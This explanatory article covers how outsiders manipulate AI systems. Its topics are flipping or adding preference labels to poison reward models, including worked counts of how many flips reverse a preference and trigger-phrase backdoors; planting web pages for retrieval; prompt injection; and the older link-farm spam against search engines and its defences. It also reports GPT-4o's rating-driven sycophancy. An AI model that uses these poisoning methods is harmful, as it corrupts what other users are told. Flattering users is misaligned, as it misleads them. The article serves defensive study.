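# Third-party manipulation of reward models and retrieval sources in AI systems

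## What outsiders can write to in an AI system

Chatbots and AI search tools depend on people outside the companies that make them, who rate answers, vote on which of two answers is better, and publish the web pages that the systems train on or look up. Third-party manipulation is the deliberate use of these ratings, votes and pages to change the answers that other people receive. Similar manipulation existed before these systems, when site owners began planting links after search engines started ranking pages by the links pointing to them.

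Every system relies on proxy signals for truth or quality, such as a link count, a star rating or a score from another model, rather than measuring them directly. Write access is an outsider's ability to add or change the material that feeds a signal. Most write access exists by design and involves no break-in. Outsiders get it through a thumbs-up button, a wiki's edit link, or a company inbox that the company's assistant searches.

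Outside material can affect an answer either by changing the model during training or by changing what the model is given when someone asks a question.

### From a preference pair to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, many of them web pages. Developers then train it further on human judgements, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This further training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

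The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt p with winning answer w and losing answer l, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log σ( r(p, w) − r(p, l) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) gives the loss in this form for image generators, and text models use the same one. If the reward model already gives a sound answer 3 points and a false answer 1 point, an honest label agrees with those scores, so the loss is only 0.13 and the training step barely changes them. If somebody flips the label, the loss rises to 2.13 and the push on the scores becomes about seven times as strong, because the method corrects most strongly where label and score disagree. Honest pairs on similar prompts counteract the false labels,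 and researchers have measured how many false labels it takes to outweigh them.

Once trained, the reward model replaces the human judges. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT is trained by having the language model produce responses to a prompt, rating them with a set of reward signals, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior for every user. A false label can therefore affect people who ask something quite different from the original prompt, if the reward model scores the two cases alike.

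Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The reward for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model in training gives the answer and the probability that the starting model gave it. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, not pairs. An auditor of a system trained in either way has no separate reward model to test.

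What outsiders can change also depends on when the feedback is collected. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes offline training, which uses a dataset collected beforehand, from online training, which uses feedback arriving as the model runs. An attacker who can only flip labels in an offline dataset must work with the existing pairs.

User ratings can alter a model with no attacker involved. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fed their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited this tendency. It also said that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.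 The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

Outsiders rarely control a whole training example. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary user of a chat product, who controls the prompt and the rating but doesn't write the answer. The user can still influence the answer through the prompt, although providers have been reassured by the fact that the model writes it and by the expectation that thousands of honest raters will dilute one dishonest one. In tests on small open models, a simulated user who controlled only the prompt and the rating got false claims into the feedback data and then into the retrained model's answers. Duan and colleagues study a contributor who can submit pairs for labelling but cannot set the labels. That attacker also needs knowledge of the image-recognition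 component inside the reward model.

### From a web page to a sentence in an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a system answer from documents fetched for the question, as well as from what the model learned in training, without changing the model's weights. The documents it can search are its retrieval corpus, such as a store of company files for an internal office assistant or the open web for an AI search tool.

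Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns the question q and every document in the corpus D into lists of numbers, and a similarity function compares them. The retriever R passes on the k closest documents. The language model F then receives the question, those documents and a standing instruction P, and produces the answer y:

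y = F( q, R(q, D), P )

Commercial search tools usually add a reranker, which cuts a larger set of candidates down to a few. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that because an answer cites only a handful of documents, a page's visibility depends largely on being one of them.

To influence an answer, a planted page must be in the index, match the question closely enough to be retrieved, survive the reranker, and supply something the model uses. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which planted text reaches the model. The conditional mention rate is the share of those runs whose answer names whatever the text promotes. If a page reaches the model in 30% of runs and half of those answers name the product, the planted promotion appears in 15% of all answers. Much of the research tests only the final stage, so it doesn't measure exposure. *SAGEO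 Arena* (2026) criticises earlier studies of page optimization for assuming that the page is already in front of the model.

An outsider's web page can change an AI system's answers within a day. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, described one test to Pierre-Louis in the Scientific American podcast *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He published an article on his own little-visited website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to displace him with her own article, but it did not work. Germain guesses that other pages had by then repeated his version, including a BBC article that called it untrue. His test is good evidence that manipulation can be fast, but weak evidence about contested subjects, because honest publishers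 had no reason to cover how journalists rank at eating hot dogs.

Members of the public can write a good part of what these tools cite on ordinary subjects. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites work by Mochizuki and colleagues in which around 30% of citations in answers to political queries came from user-generated content, meaning pages the public can post to or edit, such as Reddit threads. The figure does not measure how much of that content anyone has manipulated.

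### What counts as manipulation

System operators can define manipulation as an outsider's use of write access to move a proxy signal by misrepresenting the facts or who is behind them. Poisoning is manipulation that places false or misleading material in training data or a retrieval corpus. Three related problems produce similar symptoms but need different treatment.

Reward hacking does not require an outsider. During reinforcement learning, a model's answers drift towards whatever scores well, including answers the reward model wrongly scores highly, and this can happen even when all the labels are honest. The GPT-4o episode is close to this case, although OpenAI does not use the term. Real users gave genuine ratings, but those ratings were a poor measure of what was good for them, so banning accounts would not have fixed the problem. Outside manipulation and reward hacking can also make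 each other worse. Duan and colleagues find that once false pairs have slightly biased a reward model, repeated reinforcement learning updates increase the bias, so a small initial manipulation can lead to a large change in behaviour.

In prompt injection, an outsider plants an instruction in a document, and the attack succeeds if the model follows it instead of the user's request. A poisoned document contains a claim presented as evidence, which the model weighs along with the other evidence. Tran and colleagues class both as attacks through the corpus, and one page can carry both. A rough way to tell them apart is to imagine a person reading the page. False evidence might fool the person as well, while an instruction addressed to a machine would look odd. Screening for hidden instructions therefore does little against planted evidence. Li and colleagues go further, noting that a page rewritten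 to suit a search tool's preferences may contain neither an instruction nor a false statement.

Honest optimization is the hardest of the three to separate from manipulation. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat it. *SAGEO Arena* divides the field into "black-hat" work, which exploits a model's behaviour through malicious content, and "white-hat" work, which improves a page cooperatively. Li and colleagues, following earlier work, hold that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. Adding statistics and citations to a page raises its visibility regardless of who does it or why. Their view is probably right, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because an auditor can see pages and accounts but not motives.

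An accurate article that is paid for but not labelled as advertising is a borderline case of manipulation. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese network that publishes such articles for clients, most of them sellers of ordinary consumer goods and services. These articles would be acceptable if the only test were falsehood, but they fail the Chinese standard used in the study. China's Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable as such, and a 2024 enforcement guide extends the rule to unlabelled promotion online, so an unlabelled article promoting a client is covert advertising even if every word is true.

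The way retrieval works supports the stricter reading. An AI search tool that finds several articles recommending one bicycle appears to have several independent sources for that recommendation. If one agency wrote them all, each article may be accurate, but the sources are not independent. The accurate, unlabelled article therefore counts as manipulation under the definition above, though it is milder than a fake medical study. An operator might reasonably count such articles as one source with a stake in the product, without removing them.

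There are real objections to this. Payment leaves no trace in the text. Tang and colleagues say their data show publishing behaviour, not intent, and that a brand may have bought distribution without knowing how its agency carries it out. Advertising law also varies by country.

A company's blog post that ranks its own product first is self-serving but not disguised, since anyone can see whose website it is. Germain mentioned a study in which ChatGPT cited a page of this kind in about 44% of "best product" cases. The problem is that an AI answer may repeat the ranking to people who never open the link, whereas a list of search results shows whose page each one is.

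### An inventory of open signals

Many of these signals count accounts, so manipulating them costs at least as much as the accounts needed. The University of Cambridge runs an index of what it costs to get a fake account past the text-message check that many platforms use. Throwaway phone numbers typically sell for less than 30 US cents each, according to The Jerusalem Post, and *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) gives a low of 8 cents. Prices in the US and the UK are almost as low as in Russia. They are higher in Japan and Australia, because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. At 30 cents each, a thousand phone checks cost $300. The resulting accounts have no posting history or reputation, but a campaign aimed at retrieval may not need them, since the median Bilibili account in the network that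 Tang and colleagues mapped had nine followers.

Companies vet the annotators they hire, but AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in annotator accounts on Outlier (a data-labelling firm whose clients, documents indicate, include Google and Meta) and on similar services such as CrowdGen and Prolific. The person doing the labelling may therefore not be the person the company approved. This trade is not evidence of planted labels, and the buyers seem to be after Western pay. Duan and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker has access to annotators, and say that they cannot verify this. They also note that labelling platforms run checks, including questions with known answers and a trust score for each worker.

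| Signal | Who can write | What an identity costs | Delay before effect | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Contract workers, and anyone who obtains a worker's account | No firm price; AlgorithmWatch found accounts for sale | Until the next training run that uses the batch | Can delete the labels; must roll back or retrain the model |
| Public preference datasets | Contributors, and anyone who uploads a new dataset | Often only a free account | Until a developer downloads the data and trains on it, possibly years | Can correct the public copy; earlier downloads and trained models keep the error |
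| In-product ratings | Any user, who controls the prompt and the rating | An account; typically under 30 cents where it needs a phone check | Until the next update that uses ratings | Can roll back, at the price of the rest of the update |
| Public comparison votes | Any visitor to a site that shows two answers and asks which is better | Nothing, or the price of a login | Until the site recalculates its ranking; longer if developers train on the votes | Can delete votes and recalculate; models trained on them stay changed |
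| Community upvotes reused as labels | Any account holder on the forum | As for ratings; more for an account with standing | Until somebody collects the votes and trains on them | The forum can cancel votes; collected copies keep them |
| Crawled training pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | Nothing on many open platforms; a domain fee elsewhere | Until a crawl and then a training run, usually the longest wait | Can filter the page out for the next model; the current one keeps its effect |
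| Private document stores | Staff, and anyone whose mail, forms or uploads the store takes in | A staff login, or nothing where outside mail goes in | Until the store next updates its index | Can delete the file, then must check for copies and caches |
| Live web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page | As for crawled pages | About a day in Germain's test | Can drop the page from the index; copies elsewhere remain |

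The delays for datasets, votes, upvotes and crawled pages are inferred from the order of the steps, not measured in a timed attack. The wait for in-product ratings depends on how often a provider retrains. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks, though it does not say that each one used ratings. Live pages are the quickest route. Besides Germain's case, Tang and colleagues recount a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026 in which a paid service got major AI assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days.

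The same page can appear in two rows. A forum post that an AI search tool retrieves today may also enter the training data of a model released next year. Removing the post from the search index only stops the tool from retrieving it.

### Deleting a page and repairing a model

The last column of the table separates the signals most sharply, and the retrieval formula shows why. Deleting a page removes it from D, so the next time somebody asks the question, R can't retrieve the page and nothing from it reaches the model.

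In practice, copies of the page may survive elsewhere. Most of the assistants that Tang and colleagues tested reached the network's articles mainly through copies on portals and aggregators, so blocking the original accounts would have missed much of the material. Private stores have a similar problem. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that was supposedly deleted. Both problems arise when an operator misses some copies, and finding every copy solves them.

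An operator can't remove the effect of bad training data by deleting an entry from the weights, because each training step adjusts many of the same numbers and later steps build on the result. After a few thousand steps, no separate part of the weights belongs to one contributor. The operator can instead go back to a copy of the weights saved before the bad data went in, retrain on cleaned data, or train further and hope to overwrite the effect.

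OpenAI edited the model's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The rollout of the newer version had finished only the Friday before, so OpenAI lost little by reverting. If it had discovered the problem two updates later, reverting would have discarded months of other work.

Further training can sometimes overwrite a planted behaviour. Duan and colleagues trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, to draw Donald Trump when a prompt asked for a joker. They then ran ordinary RLHF with clean rewards on a varied set of joker prompts, and the behaviour gradually faded. These prompts contained the trigger word, which an operator may not know. It also helped that the clean RLHF came after the poisoning. False preference labels enter during RLHF itself, which is often the last major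 stage of training, so no clean stage follows unless the operator adds one.

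## How links were used to manipulate search ranking, and how search engines answered

The signal that outsiders wrote to in web search was the hyperlink. In PageRank, the scoring method that Google's founders and two colleagues described in 1998, a link from one page to another counts as a vote for the page it points to. A page with a high score of its own casts a heavier vote, and a page that links to many others splits its vote among them. The score s of a page p is:

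s(p) = c · Σ s(q)/out(q) + (1 − c)/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, out(q) is the number of links on q, and N is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor c is usually 0.85. The formula describes a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time this reader spends on it, so the average score is 1/N.

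PageRank is a proxy for a page's quality, because it measures who links to the page. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) describes rankings of this type as an integral part of search algorithms, which gave people a reason to manipulate them. Anyone who can publish pages can create links that count towards another page's rank. The last term of the formula also adds a small amount, (1 − c)/N, to every page's score, even if nobody links to it.

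### What a thousand pages buy

A link farm is a group of pages that one party controls and links together to raise the score of one of them, the target. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) showed in *Link Spam Alliances* that the target's score is highest when the supporting pages link only to the target, the target links back to them, and any links the spammer has obtained from outside the farm point to the target.

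Call the target's score t. The target splits its vote among the supporting pages, so each of them scores ct/k plus the allowance of (1 − c)/N. They pass all of this back, less damping, which gives the target c²t + ck(1 − c)/N. Adding the target's own allowance and the contribution L from outside links, then solving for t, gives:

t = L/(1 − c²) + (1 + ck)/(N(1 + c))

With c = 0.85, a thousand supporting pages and no outside links, the target's score t is 460/N, or 460 times the average page's score. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 3,000.

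The farm's 1,001 pages have a combined score of 1,001/N, exactly their share of all pages, and the way they are linked puts 46% of that on one page. Because the farm moves score around without creating any, a spammer who wants more has to own more pages. PageRank doesn't limit how many pages a spammer can own, so the limit is the cost of domains and hosting and the time it takes to set them up.

The calculation assumes that the spammer fully controls the supporting pages, that the search engine crawls all of them, that the farm links to no outside pages, and that nobody is trying to detect the farm. The resulting PageRank score doesn't determine a page's position in the results by itself, since search engines combine PageRank with other signals.

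*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) used the full August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista, grouped into 31 million sites. The 86 highest-scoring sites held 5% of all PageRank, and the next 665 held another 5%, so an average member of the second group scored about 2,300 times the average site. By the farm formula, matching that score would take roughly 5,000 supporting sites, and matching an average member of the top 86 would take about 39,000. These numbers are less demanding than they appear, because the paper counts each distinct host name as a site and gives an example of a spammer with thousands of host names on one machine.

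Spam sites did rank highly. One of the researchers checked a sample of sites by hand and found that almost 20% of the usable ones in the second-highest of twenty ranked groups were spam. In the ninth and tenth groups, the share was about half.

Outside links are worth far more than supporting pages. By the same formula, a link that delivers the score of one average page is worth 6.7 supporting pages. A link from a page that scores 1,000 times the average and has ten links is worth 667. Spammers therefore pay for links on established sites or slip them into those sites' message boards.

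Spammers can also gain by cooperating. For example, two spammers might each own a farm with a thousand supporting pages. If they remove the links back to those pages and link their two target pages to each other, each target scores 851/N instead of 460/N, because it no longer passes score to supporting pages that nobody needs to find. Larger groups can divide the gains unevenly. In a ring of ten farms of different sizes, the owner of the largest farm does worse than alone, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggest that this owner might leave or ask the others for payment to stay.

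### Starting from pages that people have checked

TrustRank, proposed by Gyöngyi and colleagues, changes only the last term of the PageRank formula, which gives every page some score regardless of its links. TrustRank limits that score to a short list of seed sites that a person has vetted, and other pages can gain trust only through a chain of links from those seeds. The method assumes that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Trust weakens with each step away from a seed, and a page with many links passes less through each.

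Without the allowance, the second half of the link farm formula disappears and the target scores L/(1 − c²), whether it has one supporting page or a million. The spammer gets only the score that comes in from outside, multiplied by at most 3.6.

The researchers spent weeks vetting seed sites. They ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from them, took the top 25,000 and kept the 7,900 or so that appeared in a major web directory. They examined 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178. All 178 were run by an identifiable organisation, such as a government body, a university or a company, because the researchers wanted seeds that would not turn into spam within a few years.

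Virtually no spam remained in the top five TrustRank groups. Spam sites in PageRank's second group fell by seven groups on average under TrustRank, while most good sites stayed about where they were. Of the sample sites in the top ten TrustRank groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups left out 45% of the good sites. TrustRank also can't separate good sites from spam among the 13 million sites that no other site linked to, because both score zero. One of the method's inventors judged which sites were spam, although he trained with search-company staff first.

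To beat TrustRank, a spammer needs links from sites the seeds trust, and the researchers already knew of two ways to get them. Spammers posted links on unmoderated message boards belonging to good sites. They also built "honey pots", pages that attracted honest links with useful content, such as copies of software documentation, and carried hidden links to spam. Spammers could also manipulate the seed selection. Many of the sites that ranked highest as candidate seeds were spam, because spammers had copied an entire large public web directory and so appeared to link to everything. The filter on directory listings removed most of these copies before manual review.

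The two calculations can also be combined to find farms. A search engine computes each site's ordinary PageRank, then a second score with random jumps limited to known good sites. The difference, as a share of the ordinary score, is the site's relative spam mass. A farm with no outside links has a relative spam mass near 100%. On the AltaVista data, the method flagged 25,000 sites, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that about 95% were the targets of very large link farms.

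The method fails against spammers who buy or plant enough good links. If the farm of a thousand pages gets an outside link that delivers 1,000 times the average score, from a source the search engine considers good, the target scores about 3,500/N. Only 13% of that is spam mass, so the target looks like a popular site even though the farm is still there.

Search engines can also look for link farms by their structure. Machine-made farms tend to be regular, with improbable numbers of pages that have exactly the same number of links, and earlier researchers found that most such outliers were spam. Spammers responded by making their farms irregular, which lowered their scores somewhat. Another test looks for groups of pages that amplify the score coming into them by nearly 1/(1 − c), or 6.7 times. This test still detects irregular farms, but it also flags groups of bloggers who often link to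 one another, so a person has to check the results.

### Which scoring rules fake accounts can beat

The allowance is a weakness in any system that scores participants by what other participants say about them. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) studies this problem for reputation systems in general, where accounts vouch for one another and a rule turns the vouching into scores. An attacker can create fake accounts, called Sybils, and have them vouch for each other freely.

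Their impossibility result is that no symmetric rule is rank-sybilproof. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that swapping the names on the accounts swaps the scores and changes nothing else. PageRank is symmetric. A rule is rank-sybilproof if no one can use fake accounts to catch up with somebody who ranked above them. According to Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), the result holds even if the attacker may add only one account.

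An attacker who can create unlimited accounts can copy the entire network, with one fake account for every real one and the same links between them. A symmetric rule gives each fake account the same score as the real one it copies. The attacker, who may have started near the bottom, then owns a copy of the top account that ties for first place.

The theorem doesn't cover a rule that gives every account the same score, but such a rule is useless. The theorem shows that some attacker in some network can gain, but not how much, and the gain may be small where accounts are expensive. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a result about global rules, which give each account one score for everybody, as opposed to personalized rules, where the score depends on who is asking. *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms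 Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) summarises it in a similar way. But the theorem covers only symmetric rules, and a global rule need not be symmetric. TrustRank is global, but it treats 178 named sites differently from all others, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

A fixed set of trusted starting points breaks the symmetry, because a copy of a trusted site isn't on the list. That makes protection possible, but how much an operator gets depends on the rule:

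| Rule | Where trust starts | What fake accounts can still do |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Every account | Raise the attacker's score; more accounts always help |
| PageRank from a fixed start | One account or a vetted list | Raise the attacker's score; the first one helps and the rest add nothing |
| Personalized hitting time: the chance that a random reader from the start reaches the account before stopping | The account that is asking | Nothing, once the attacker has stopped vouching for others |
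| Max-flow: how much trust can flow from the start to the account | A fixed account | Lower a rival's score, but not raise the attacker's own |
| PathRank: how short the path is from the start to the account | A fixed account | Nothing |

The entry for PageRank from a fixed start agrees with the link farm calculation. One supporting page that exchanges links with the target multiplies the score the target gets from outside the farm by 3.6, and adding a thousand more supporting pages does not raise it further.

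Stannat and colleagues call max-flow rank-sybilproof, but Loiseau says it isn't, and a small example supports Loiseau. Suppose the trusted starting account vouches for Ann with weight 3 and for Bob with weight 2, and Ann vouches for Bob with weight 2. Ann's score is 3, the most trust that can reach her, and Bob's is 4, including 2 that reach him through Ann. Ann then opens a second account and moves her link to Bob onto it, without vouching for the new account. Her score stays at 3, but Bob's falls to 2, so she now ranks above him.

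Stannat and colleagues point out that under max-flow no fake account can score higher than the attacker, but the fakes' total score has no limit. If an attacker with a score of 3 vouches fully for a hundred fakes, each of them can also score 3. This is harmless in a list that shows only the best result, but dangerous in a system that counts how many sources agree, as an AI search tool may.

Resisting fake accounts also reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which max-flow and a shortest-path rule were worse than PageRank at distinguishing good participants from bad ones when nobody was cheating. In their own simulations with cheaters, personalized hitting time did best. Their analysis assumes that honest accounts never vouch for fake ones. Selling a link breaks that assumption, whichever scoring rule is used.

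### Deciding which links count

Search companies also changed which links counted toward ranking. In January 2005, Google, Yahoo and MSN introduced nofollow, a tag for links that search engines should not treat as endorsements. It was meant for places like blog comments, where strangers write the links. A tagged link in a spam comment adds nothing to L in the farm formula. In 2019 Google began treating the tag as a hint rather than a command, and added separate tags for paid links and for links in user-generated content.

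Nofollow works only if the site owner applies it. Software can do this automatically for comments, but an owner who sells links has a strong reason to leave the tag off, because the buyer is paying for a link that counts toward ranking. The tag therefore did much more against links planted without the owner's knowledge than against links the owner sold.

Google's Penguin update of April 2012 targeted bought links and other link schemes. In its early form, Penguin could lower the ranking of a whole site because of the links pointing to it. A site owner who cleaned up those links had to wait for Google to run Penguin again, and nearly two years passed between the run of October 2014 and the next one.

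Punishing a site for its incoming links also makes a new attack possible. Site owners don't control who links to them, so someone could buy spam links to a competitor's site and hope that Google would punish the competitor. In October 2012 Google offered a partial remedy, a tool that let owners ask it to ignore particular links. In September 2016 it made Penguin a continuous part of its main ranking system and said that Penguin would now devalue spam links instead of demoting the whole site.

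Ignoring bad links removes most of the reason to plant them on a rival, but it also makes buying links less risky. If a link costs $100 and one in five gets past the filter, a working link costs $500, and the other four do no further harm. Google has kept manual penalties for flagrant cases, which preserves some deterrent. Still, a policy of ignoring bad links depends much more on catching most of them than a policy of punishing does, because a buyer who gets caught loses so little.

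### What enforcement did to spam campaigns

In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) studied how measures against search spam affect spammers' business. They collected search results for sixteen luxury brands over eight months and traced the counterfeit shops they found to 52 campaigns. They also estimated the shops' orders to compare search visibility with sales.

Campaigns lost orders when Google pushed them far enough down the results, but the measures in use were too patchy and too slow to do this to most of them. Google demoted or labelled only some of the pages. Brand owners went to court to seize the web addresses of shops, but a campaign could keep its search position, the expensive part of the operation, and send visitors to a replacement shop at another address.

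Investigators can trace a campaign to sell counterfeit handbags through the shop and payment method it needs. This is unusual, because a campaign meant only to persuade people of something has neither.

### Links and clicks in 2025 and 2026

Google still fights link spam with continuous filtering and occasional larger updates. Its August 2025 spam update took almost four weeks to roll out.

Some spammers now pay to publish pages on an established site instead of buying links from it, and those pages rank well because of the site's reputation. Google has prohibited this since 2024 under its "site reputation abuse" policy. Enforcement is contentious because news publishers earn money from hosting commercial partners' pages. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting publishers under the policy.

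Clicks can be manipulated too. Testimony in 2023 in the US antitrust case against Google described Navboost, a ranking system that uses records of which results people clicked on. An outsider can add to those records by paying people, or running software, to search for a phrase and click on a chosen result. Google's spam policies forbid automated searches. Outsiders can't easily tell how well click manipulation works, partly because the people who publish successes are often selling the service.

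By 2026, part of this business had moved from selling links to selling text that AI systems will find, as the Chinese article network does. TrustRank assumes that good sites rarely link to bad ones. That assumption doesn't hold up well for the portals that copy such articles, because a trusted portal that republishes whatever it receives will regularly link to bad sites.

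## How much false preference data it takes to shift a reward model, and how to catch it

The number of false preference labels needed to change a reward model's scores depends less on the size of the dataset than on how many honest labels cover the same subject.

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns paired comparisons into scores. For a prompt p and two answers a and b, it gives the probability that a rater prefers a:

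P(a beats b) = e^r(p, a) / ( e^r(p, a) + e^r(p, b) ) = σ( r(p, a) − r(p, b) )

This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. The training loss given earlier is the negative logarithm of the probability for the answer that won, so minimizing it yields the scores that make the recorded labels most likely. If the same difference between answers decides many comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses.

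### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, and in 1,000 of them only one of two otherwise equally good answers has a particular feature, such as advising the user to see a doctor. Honest raters prefer the answer with the feature 700 times and the other answer 300 times. The fitted reward gap between the two answers is ln(700/300), or about 0.85.

An attacker who flips 100 of the 700 labels leaves a split of 600 to 400, and the gap falls to 0.41. Flipping 201 leaves 499 to 501, so the reward model scores the answer without the feature slightly higher. Those 201 labels are 0.2% of the dataset but 20% of the labels that concern the feature.

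An attacker needs to flip the fewest labels on subjects where honest raters disagree. Reversing a 550 to 450 split would take 51 flips, while reversing a 950 to 50 split would take 451.

Overall accuracy barely changes. On new honest comparisons, the reversed model agrees with raters on 300 of every 1,000 pairs that depend on the feature, down from 700. On a test set with the same mix as the whole dataset, its accuracy drops by 0.4 percentage points.

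Random mistakes do much less damage, so a dataset can tolerate many of them and still be easy to manipulate. If careless raters flipped 1% of all labels, about ten of those flips would involve the feature, and the gap would fall from 0.85 to 0.83. Random flips would reverse the preference only if they affected more than half of all labels.

The example considers the feature on its own and assumes that the model fits the labels exactly. In a real reward model, labels on similar subjects also affect the score, and the size of that effect can only be found by experiment.

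### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The figures that people still quote come from four papers. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, because commercial providers charge by length. Their method, RankPoison, flips labels in favour of longer answers but avoids the flips that would most disturb the model's safety training. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to push one chosen answer to the top or bottom of a reward model's scores.

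In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) kept the existing labels and added preference pairs that favored answers mentioning a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a chosen tone. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered pairs so that a trigger phrase in the prompt would make a model mention a chosen subject or give worse answers. They trained with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

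| Experiment | Models | Data and share poisoned | Effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset of about 330,000 pairs; 5% of labels flipped | Longer answers than the clean model on 73.1% of prompts | Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | A 30,000-pair version of the same dataset; 0.3% of labels flipped | 100% success in both promoting and demoting the chosen answer | Minimal loss of accuracy |
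| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5: 3 billion parameters for the reward model, 11 billion for the language model | Added pairs equal to 1% of SHP (349,000 pairs from Reddit votes) or 4.6% of part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (44,000 pairs) | 18 of 24 attempts succeeded | Accuracy on clean pairs unchanged |
| Fu and colleagues | 21 open models, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 3% of HH-RLHF | Mentions of the chosen subject rose by between 1 and 82 percentage points, depending on the model | Less helpful answers to trigger prompts from the most affected models |

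The smallest figure, 0.3% from Wu and colleagues, amounts to about 90 labels. They attribute the low figure to the dataset, which compares a fairly limited set of prompts and answers, so many pairs contain answers close or identical to the target. A few flips could therefore cover most of the evidence about that answer. They did only one run because of the computing it required. They also used poisoned reward models to train a language model, which chose the target answer 93% of the time when 1% of labels were flipped, compared with under 1% without the attack.

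The same methods were less effective on other kinds of data. In simulated robot control, flipping 10% of labels gave a success rate of just over 50% in two of three environments. On comparisons built from Amazon product ratings, flipping 1% gave a success rate of 60–70%. The 0.3% result is therefore good evidence that a repetitive dataset can be very fragile, but weak evidence about preference data in general.

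Careful selection of which labels to flip mattered in RankPoison too. When Wang and colleagues instead flipped the same number at random from the labels that favoured the shorter answer, the model's answers were longer on only 57.1% of prompts, and harmful answers rose further, to 13.7%. A version that lengthened only answers to questions containing the word "How" also raised harmful answers to other questions from 8.5% to 14.3%, which a safety test could pick up.

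*Best-of-Venom* used a fairly lenient test of success. The share of answers naming the subject in the intended tone had to rise over three rounds of training and reach at least 10%. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant a positive tone, the model named the subject in at least 95% of its answers, even when it had nothing to do with the question, which any user would notice. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in 3% of answers or fewer. The attacker could influence the model in two ways, because the false answers went into both the reward model's data and the examples that the language model copied during fine-tuning.

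In *PoisonBench*, the same share of poisoned pairs had very different effects depending on the model and the subject being promoted. Averaged over four subjects, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. In Llama-3-8B, mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points and mentions of Donald Trump by 86. An operator therefore can't estimate the damage from the share of poisoned pairs alone.

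Fu and colleagues fitted a curve in which the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the poisoned share, and concluded that even a tiny share can change a model substantially. Their curve, however, implies little effect at the smallest shares. If the logarithms are natural, the fit for Llama-3-8B and Tesla predicts mentions in 0.25% of answers at a 1% poisoned share, 4.5% at 3% and nearly 80% at 5%. The fit is also rough. For Qwen-1.5-14B, it predicts mentions in about 6% of answers at a 3% share, where the main experiment measured a rise of about 65 percentage points.

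### Why flipping labels can be cheap and adding pairs expensive

Later theory explains much of this spread. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses DPO for a simplified model whose preferences depend on fixed features of each answer. In that setting, flipping a label changes the training gradient, which determines how the model is updated, by the same amount at every stage of training.

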